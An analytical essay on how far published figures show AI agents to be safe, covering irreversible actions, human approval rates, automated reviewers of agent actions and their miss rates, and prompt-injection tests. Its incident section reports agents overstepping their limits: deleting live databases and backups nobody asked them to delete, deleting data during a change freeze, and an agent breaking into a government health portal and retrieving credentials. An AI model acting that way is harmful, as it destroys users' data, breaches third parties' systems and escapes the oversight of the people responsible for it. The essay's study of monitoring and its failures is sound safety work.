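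Simulated data may be the most practical way to check Claude's labels for rare actions. A provider could build a simulated company with known backups, approval rules and outgoing messages, let agents work there, and have Claude label their calls. The provider would know the correct label for every call and could include thousands of irreversible ones, instead of searching for a few hundred among 100,000 real calls. It would still need some answers from real deployers, because Claude may label calls from a simulated company much more accurately than calls from a real one.

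## Does a small share of irreversible actions mean that agents are safe?

Even if exactly 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, that wouldn't show that agents are safe. The figure is good evidence that most single mistakes would be easy to correct, but a few serious mistakes can do more harm than many minor ones. Anthropic also hasn't published how many of the irreversible actions had a person involved. And an agent can do lasting harm just by reading data it shouldn't see.

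### The case for reassurance

Suppose a coding agent breaks part of a shop's website. The programmer runs the tests, sees one fail and restores the earlier version, losing a few minutes. About half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were software work, where errors are often fixed this way. Anthropic describes software as unusually easy to supervise because people can test the output, compare versions and review changes before release. A faulty edit reaches customers only if all of these checks miss it. For example, if tests catch 80% of faulty edits and a colleague's review catches half of the rest, 10% reach customers.

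There is also some evidence that people can step in less often without getting worse results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic's employees, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are probably better than most users at noticing a bad result.

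The argument is weaker outside software, because reversibility helps only if someone notices the error in time, and errors there can be harder to notice. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is as easy to correct as a wrong line of code, but no test fails because of it, so it may stay there until somebody has relied on it.

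### What the errors cost

Suppose a company's agents make a million calls, of which 8,000 (0.8%) are irreversible. Reversible and irreversible calls both go wrong 1% of the time. An error costs $5 if the call is reversible and $5,000 if it is irreversible.

| | Calls | Errors | Cost of each error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 992,000 | 9,920 | $5 | $49,600 |
| Irreversible | 8,000 | 80 | $5,000 | $400,000 |

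The irreversible calls account for about 89% of the expected loss. The 1% error rate doesn't affect this percentage, because it applies to both kinds of call and cancels out. If an irreversible error costs *R* times as much as a reversible one, the irreversible calls' share of the loss is

0.008*R* / (0.008*R* + 0.992).

This is 7% when *R* is 10, 45% when *R* is 100 and 89% when *R* is 1,000. It reaches 50% when *R* is 124.

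The $5,000 figure is invented and may be far too high for most irreversible actions. An email with a misspelt name costs almost nothing. If one irreversible error in 50 costs $5,000 and the other 49 cost $5 each, the average is about $105, and irreversible calls account for only 14% of the loss. Agents may also make fewer mistakes on irreversible actions, for example because they have been told to double-check before sending anything. If such mistakes were ten times rarer but still cost $5,000 each, their share of the loss would fall from 89% to 45%. Anthropic's post gives neither costs nor error rates, so readers can't tell which case is closest to the truth.

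The cost of an error also varies between companies. Xu and colleagues note that the same kind of write action can be harmless for an analyst with read-only access, costly for a software company and catastrophic in financial operations. In their simulated portfolio, an insurer charged every customer of a product the same price. Customers with little to lose paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per episode (one customer's task from start to finish), while financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. The amounts depend on the losses the researchers assumed, but they illustrate that an average cost is a poor estimate of the cost to any particular company.

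A small share of irreversible actions does make careful checking affordable. Xu and colleagues' rule is to intervene when the expected reduction in loss is at least as large as the added cost. If a person can check a call for $2, checking all 8,000 irreversible calls costs $16,000, which pays for itself if the checks prevent 4% of the $400,000 loss. Checking the reversible calls as well would cost almost $2 million and prevent at most $49,600 of losses. Targeting the irreversible calls works only if the company can recognise them before they run, and if the people who check them notice what is wrong.

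### Errors that happen together

Expected loss also leaves out whether errors happen together. If each company's agents made mistakes independently, an insurer with thousands of customers could predict its total payout fairly well. But Stein notes that many agents run on the same models, so one faulty update could cause failures at many companies at once.

Xu and colleagues work out what this does to the average loss per customer. Suppose a shared failure has probability *f* and raises each customer's expected loss by *D*. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

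*f*(1 − *f*)*D*²

instead of zero. With a 1% chance of a failure that costs each customer $1,000, the expected extra loss is only $10 per customer, but the standard deviation is about $100, however many customers there are. A year of cheap, reversible errors is therefore weak evidence about the next year, because the shared failure may simply not have happened yet.

Irreversible calls are also spread unevenly across sessions. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 45% of 100-call sessions would contain no irreversible calls (0.992¹⁰⁰), and the other 55% would contain at least one.

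In practice, irreversible calls cluster in certain jobs, such as sales outreach. Suppose the million calls come from 10,000 sessions of 100 calls each. If the sessions that contain irreversible calls have 20 each, only 400 sessions (4%) contain any. The share would be 0.8% if every call in those sessions were irreversible, and 80% if each had only one irreversible call. Most companies therefore face less risk than the 55% suggests, while the few whose agents send messages or move money all day face much more.

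### How many irreversible calls have a human in the loop?

The expected loss matters less if a competent person checks every irreversible call, but Anthropic's 73% and 0.8% don't show whether that happens. For a million calls, let *x* be the number of irreversible calls with no human involved. The published shares fix everything else in the table:

| | Human involved | No human involved | Total |
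|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 8,000 − *x* | *x* | 8,000 |
| Other | 722,000 + *x* | 270,000 − *x* | 992,000 |
| Total | 730,000 | 270,000 | 1,000,000 |

No cell can be negative, so *x* must be between 0 and 8,000, and the published figures are consistent with both extremes. At *x* = 0, a person is involved in every irreversible call. At *x* = 8,000, nobody is involved in any of them, and all 730,000 calls that involve a person are reversible.

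The gap between the bounds is wide because irreversible calls are rare. If *I* is the share of calls that are irreversible and *U* is the share made without human involvement, the share that is both is at least the larger of 0 and *I* + *U* − 100%, and at most the smaller of *I* and *U*. More than 99.2% of all calls would need human involvement to guarantee that a person was involved in even one irreversible call.

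If irreversibility and human involvement were unrelated, 27% of the irreversible calls, or 2,160, would lack a human. They are probably related, but it isn't clear in which direction. Deployers often require approval specifically for irreversible actions, which would make *x* smaller. But many irreversible actions are routine messages, which companies automate because nobody wants to read each one. The high autonomy score for meeting reminders in Anthropic's sample is weak evidence that at least some irreversible calls run unattended, since the score doesn't measure supervision.

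Anthropic could probably resolve this with data it already has. Claude judged both human involvement and risk for the sampled calls, so the company would only need to count the irreversible calls labelled as having no human involved. It could publish that count without revealing anything about a customer. It could also count the irreversible calls that came from agents with no visible safeguards, which could likewise be anywhere from none to all of them.

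Even if *x* were 0, people might not have controlled the irreversible calls, because Anthropic defines a human in the loop so broadly. A more useful table would split the "human involved" column into calls that a person approved beforehand, calls that a person was watching and could have stopped, and calls where a person had only started the work.

### Harm from reading

A call that only reads data can cause harm if confidential data then reaches someone who shouldn't have it. A simple classification counts such a call as harmless, so the share of irreversible calls, used so far as the measure of danger, can miss this risk. Stein cites mistakes by deployed agents that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

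A count of tool calls can miss a disclosure of private information. Suppose a hospital's agent looks up the wrong Mrs Jones and tells a caller her diagnosis. The count includes the lookup but not the disclosure, because the agent's reply is ordinary text rather than a tool call.

Counting every read of confidential data as irreversible would overstate the risk. Doctors' agents, for example, routinely open patient records for people who are entitled to see them. The harm depends on who receives the information and whether they had permission, and an agent's transcript often doesn't show either. How much of the harm a company can repair also depends on the data. It can replace a leaked password within minutes, although someone may already have used it, but it can't make a leaked diagnosis private again.

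### Harm from combined steps

Stein also notes that some agent actions are harmful individually and others only in combination. For example, an agent might delete an old backup on Monday to free disk space, which does no damage while the live database exists. On Tuesday it makes a mistake while rebuilding the live database. The mistake would normally be recoverable, but the only backup is gone. An analyst looking at each action separately could reasonably label both as reversible.

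Small payments can also add up. If the kitchenware shop requires approval only for refunds above £100, an agent that wrongly refunds £60 to each of 500 customers pays out £30,000 without needing approval.

Agents can also piece together private information from things they are allowed to read, as did the agent that worked out employees' salaries from files it was allowed to open. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a model was researching wildfire statistics through a fire-history service in New South Wales. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the model used queries to infer details about the database that the service hadn't meant to make public. Those details are probably less sensitive than salaries.

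The steps can also come from different agents. One banking agent that withdraws its owner's savings does nothing unusual, but if thousands of agents respond to the same rumour within a minute, the bank may run out of cash. Stein considers such risks mostly theoretical and says they haven't yet materialised. Any measure that scores calls or sessions separately would miss them, because every withdrawal could be correct, authorised and low-risk by itself.

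### Four incidents

In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the founder said it deleted the data and the backups in a single call. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the company lost months of data and had a 30-hour outage.

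The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the hosting company, Railway, allowed one call to delete everything without confirmation. The loss may not have been permanent, since ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data, though it says a full reconstruction would take weeks.

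William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had better luck. He asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were recoverable through Dropbox.

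Both agents deleted important files that nobody had asked them to delete. The damage differed mainly because Baude had a usable copy elsewhere, while PocketOS kept its backups with the original data.

The other two incidents mainly involved reading. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. During a task to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria, the agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance.

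Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI later notified the agency. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything, opened patient records, or accessed credentials. However, a later OpenAI statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

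Nobody stopped the agent or noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an Australian investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect it.

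The same review found a case in which OpenAI agents only read data. They retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey statistics from a Victorian health reporting system. IT-Online reports that it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the Victorian agency's policies.

| Incident | Type of action | Could anyone undo it? | Who was watching? |
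|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleting a database and its backups | At least partly, with the hosting company's help | Nobody had to confirm the deletion |
| Baude's notes | Deleting files | Yes, from Dropbox | The user was at lunch |
| Medicare portal | Reading non-public files and writing a test file | The test file could be removed, but not the disclosure | Nobody noticed until a later review |
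| Victorian health system | Reading configuration details and statistics | There was no change to undo | OpenAI found it in a later review |

A count of irreversible calls wouldn't show how serious these incidents were. The PocketOS deletion was a single call, so it would count the same as a meeting reminder. The Medicare session might add nothing to the count, even though it led to a government taskforce and a review of official systems. But the political response isn't a good measure of harm either, because OpenAI's account suggests that the agent did little direct damage in that session.

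The incidents also show that having a human in the loop can mean little. Baude had given Claude its task and was coming back to check on it, so his session would probably count as supervised under Anthropic's definition. A safeguard can be just as weak. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that, by Lemkin's account, this happened during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. An analyst who saw the freeze in the agent's instructions could have counted the deletion as a call with a safeguard.

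### What incidents can't show

These cases show that such failures can happen. They can also reveal a weakness that is worth fixing even if the failure is rare. For example, a company can decide to keep its backups separate from its databases without knowing how often agents delete databases.

Incident counts don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions the incidents came from. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells data security software, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That would be about one session in 5,300 if the cases came from a million sessions, or about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera also can't count incidents that nobody noticed or that companies didn't disclose.

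The number of reported cases is a poor guide to trends for the same reason. If incidents double while sessions grow fourfold, the rate has halved. Claude's role in both deletions above doesn't show that it is more dangerous than other models, because a widely used model will be involved in more accidents even if its accident rate is the same. The cases also don't show that agents are worse than people, since employees delete databases too.

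Even the number of known cases can be uncertain. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its release. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system but didn't completely rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, though that would take months of work. It is therefore unclear whether this should count as an agent incident, and whether it should count as irreversible.

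Press reports probably also overrepresent sudden, visible damage. A company notices within minutes that its database is gone, but it may never notice that an agent has read a file. The Medicare breach became known because OpenAI searched what it called "billions" of past runs. That figure can't be used to calculate how often agents break into websites, since many of those runs may have had no access to outside websites. To calculate that rate, OpenAI would need to publish how many runs had such access and how many of those broke into something.

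Finding no serious errors would be informative if we knew how many irreversible calls were checked. A company that checks *n* independent irreversible calls and finds none with a serious error can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. For 8,000 calls, that is about one in 2,700. Agents that made a billion calls would make 8 million irreversible ones, so a rate just below this limit would still mean about 3,000 serious errors.

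Insurance could eventually provide better figures, because an insurer knows both how many agents it covers and how many claims it pays. Xu and colleagues argue that the covered agents would need a defined role with limited permissions for their records to be comparable. A shop could then learn something about its own refund agent from the claim rate for refund agents, though that rate would leave out unnoticed errors and any harm the policy didn't cover.

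## How many dangerous actions does human approval catch?

Asking a person to approve risky actions prevents harm only if that person refuses the dangerous ones, and Claude Code users refuse very few requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users are much stricter about plans, rejecting 39% of Claude's proposals for how to carry out a task. Anthropic suggests that many users approve permission prompts by reflex, which may well be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it.

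### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose one approval prompt in a thousand is for a dangerous action. A reviewer who catches every dangerous action and approves everything else has an approval rate of 99.9%, and someone who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. It is therefore hard to tell from the approval rate how many dangerous actions people catch.

The approval rate depends on three numbers:

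approval rate = 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*.

Here *d* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* is the catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops) and *f* is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses). Users who approve 97% of prompts refuse 30 in a thousand. If only one in a thousand is dangerous, at least 29 of the 30 refused actions are harmless, and the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

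People often reject an agent's actions for reasons other than danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65% said they intervene when an agent misunderstands the task, but only 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people read plans, but not that they ignore permission prompts. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are bored, since OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it examines.

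We could learn more from an approval rate if dangerous prompts were common. If 10% of prompts were dangerous, a 97% approval rate would mean that users approved at least 70% of dangerous actions. But nobody has published the share of real prompts that are dangerous. Researchers can measure the catch rate directly by planting dangerous commands and counting how many people refuse them.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

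Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. Each tester worked on a coding exercise and answered permission prompts. Partway through the session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which an automated reviewer allows or blocks actions in place of the user.

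The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other cells in the table were calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
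| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people and the reviewer seem to miss some of the same commands. A person checking for the reviewer's mistakes might therefore catch even fewer than 13.6% of them. But people may read a prompt more carefully when it is the only one that day than when they have already answered fifty that afternoon.

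The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's catch rate stayed the same. Fading attention is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly from the start may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain some of the drop. Placing the dangerous command at random would help rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

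### Do the results apply to real work?

With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. A larger source of doubt is that people may behave differently in their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had no database or customers of their own to lose. Programmers might read more carefully when a command could wipe out their own project, or less carefully when they have a deadline and nobody is evaluating them. The 13.6% could be too low or too high for real work, but the real rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the automated reviewer.

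The planted commands may also have been unusually easy for the reviewer to catch. Auto mode checks whether the user asked for an action, and a command swapped in for another probably has little to do with the task. Real mistakes by agents often look like a reasonable next step. If the user has asked for a tidier project, a command that deletes the wrong folder is harder to recognise as a mistake than one unrelated to the request.

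The experiment also doesn't compare false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch all 1,053 commands but be useless. Anthropic measured the automated reviewer's false alarms separately, on its employees' traffic, but doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, is convinced that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he notes that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

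### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 means harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

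This comparison covers people's own work, so it avoids the experiment's main weakness. But the users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more harm. That would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

The result also depends on which sessions Anthropic's systems flag. Suppose each setting has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm. If the systems flag 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 24/380 = 6.3% in manual mode and 24/1,000 = 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two settings are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each setting, so readers can't rule out this explanation.

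Some of the harmful actions may never have produced a prompt, so the 6.3% also isn't a miss rate for people who read one. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so part of its advantage may come from checking commands that manual mode would have run without approval. That benefits those users, but it doesn't show how well people judge the prompts they see.

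Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and people catch 13.6% of them when a prompt appears, human approval stops at most about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%).

### Independent experiments

Independent researchers have found higher catch rates than Anthropic did, but dangerous requests were much more common in their studies. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, six of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

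| What the prompt showed | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs of the call as well | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

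People cannot judge some requests from a short description. In one scenario, the user wants the company's auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. Even an attentive person would probably approve, because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. Some of the failures with simple prompts therefore came from missing information rather than inattention.

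More information clearly helped, but the benefit of arranging it better is less certain. After adjusting for other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4.

Half the requests were dangerous, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Even those with the simplest prompt refused 27% of all requests, compared with 3% in Claude Code. In real use, most prompts would be harmless. If one in a thousand were dangerous, someone who spent 33 seconds on each would need about nine hours of reading, on average, to reach a dangerous one. Few people would keep that up, so catch rates in everyday work are probably lower than these.

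*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

For a second group, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and sent the other ten to the participant for approval. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of those seven. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't produce better decisions. Sending only the hard cases to people does little good if they approve the actions they should block.

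Yan also had a third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the people who reviewed every action individually, by about 20 percentage points.

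However, not every unrequested action is dangerous. Among participants who were asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which does little harm and may be welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Participants evidently distinguished between minor and serious actions, so the overall catch rate understates how well they would block the serious ones.

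Supervising an agent more actively doesn't guarantee that people find its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found the defects varied a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking an agent's work. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

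These studies measure different things, so their results don't combine into one human catch rate. The rates range from 13.6% when a single dangerous command appears among many ordinary ones to 76% when half the requests are dangerous and the prompt explains them well. For coding agents that ask for approval often and are usually right, a rate near the lower end seems more likely.

### Does attention fade with practice?

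The usual explanation for missed prompts is habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. Research on software found this long before AI agents existed. Wu and colleagues cite work showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. Hossain and colleagues cite studies in which few people paid attention to permission screens when installing apps, and others in which people accepted consent forms that looked like familiar boilerplate. How much people ignored a warning also depended heavily on its design.

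Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same pattern in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a project's code. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest, and the number of comments on the code fell by 22%. The approval rate rose less between the first and second halves of each reviewer's history, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

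Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments points to less careful reading. But the agents may have improved over the seven months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so the study is only weak evidence of habituation.

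Developers who carefully review an agent's code are only slightly more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often do so for at least one type. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the share was 61%. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read secrets, but 21% still often approved this without close review.

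Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, and they don't show that awareness makes people careless. But they give reason to doubt that more warnings about agents would make people read more approval prompts.

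Attackers could also wear out the people who approve an agent's actions, or show them harmless-looking summaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates both kinds of attack.

### How an automated reviewer sorts actions

Auto mode doesn't send every action to its reviewer. Anthropic divides actions into three groups:

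- Tools that only read or search are always allowed, as are narrow types of command that the user has approved in advance.
- Edits to files inside the project are allowed without review, because the user can check and reverse them with version control.
- The reviewer judges everything else case by case, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

Suppose a programmer at the kitchenware shop asks Claude Code to change a kettle's price in the website's code. The agent can search for the old price and edit the file without review. If it then tries to publish the new version to the live site, the reviewer has to decide whether the programmer asked for that.

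The reviewer considers what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tries to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be irreversible.

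The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because a web page or file could contain planted instructions. But without this information, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job 123", the reviewer may not know whether the agent looked up that number or guessed it.

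The session usually continues after the reviewer blocks an action. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### False alarms and misses

The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reasons through the case and decides again. In March, Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

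| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses on 52 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If 100 of 100,000 actions were dangerous, the quick decision alone would catch about 93 and wrongly block about 8,500 harmless actions. With both stages, the reviewer would catch 83 and wrongly block about 400. Anthropic has in effect accepted ten more misses to avoid about 8,100 false alarms. Even so, only about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous. That is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm, whereas thousands of false alarms could drive users to turn the reviewer off.

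The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which about 9 were missed. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases may not be typical, either. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for the reviewer to catch, the true miss rate is higher.

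In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

Other tests found different miss rates, ranging from 5.7% to 81%. The reviewer missed 11% of the commands planted in the experiment with testers, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data in the March test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later helped Anthropic test the reviewer against synthetic attacks. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the projects it protects. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and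 colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. They attribute this to testing a different kind of work from Anthropic's real traffic.

A miss rate depends on both the reviewer and the particular set of dangerous actions under review. A company that mostly gives its agent precise instructions can expect fewer misses than one whose staff give vague instructions such as "tidy this up", but neither can take its own rate from a published test.

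In its March post, Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how paid testers respond to prompts, and few of them seem to have been careful.

### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI and Cursor have built similar systems, both called Auto-review. When Codex requests to act outside its sandbox, OpenAI's reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment and the likely effects, and can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe Cursor's reviewer as a small, fast model that can open files before it decides, so it can read a script that an agent tries to run instead of judging it by its name.

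| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, and edits inside the project | Actions inside the sandbox | Actions on an allowlist or in a sandbox |
| Blocks | 0.4% of ordinary calls by employees | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | About 4% of actions reviewed |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases; 11% of planted commands | About 10% of synthetic cases | Not published |

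The block rates aren't comparable because they have different denominators. The miss rates of Codex and Claude Code are also hard to compare, although they look similar, because OpenAI used invented cases of an agent going too far, while Anthropic's 17% comes from real ones. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test with. They also tested OpenAI's reviewer on invented prompt injections, where it caught 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. When they included destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate fell to 90.2%, although they consider many of the additional misses too minor to block.

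Cursor tested its reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its employees' sessions and on invented cases involving secrets, live data and planted instructions. Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly, and took mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear. They don't publish the share of dangerous actions it catches, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gives.

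Only one published test compares two of the products on the same attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This is weak evidence about which reviewer is better. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to catch. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol without restrictions succeeded 19.03% of the time. Auto-review and its sandbox together cut that rate by about 69%, which is useful but well short of the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review that might do better.

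### Automated review becomes the default

Automated review went from optional to the normal setting within a few months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that in March, auto mode was available only to customers on Claude's Team plan whose administrator had turned it on. Everyone else had to approve each file edit and shell command by default.

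On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Users and administrators who had chosen another setting could keep it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on the same plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval is still the default for some uses, including sessions that other software runs through Anthropic's development kit. Cursor has also made its reviewer the default for new users.

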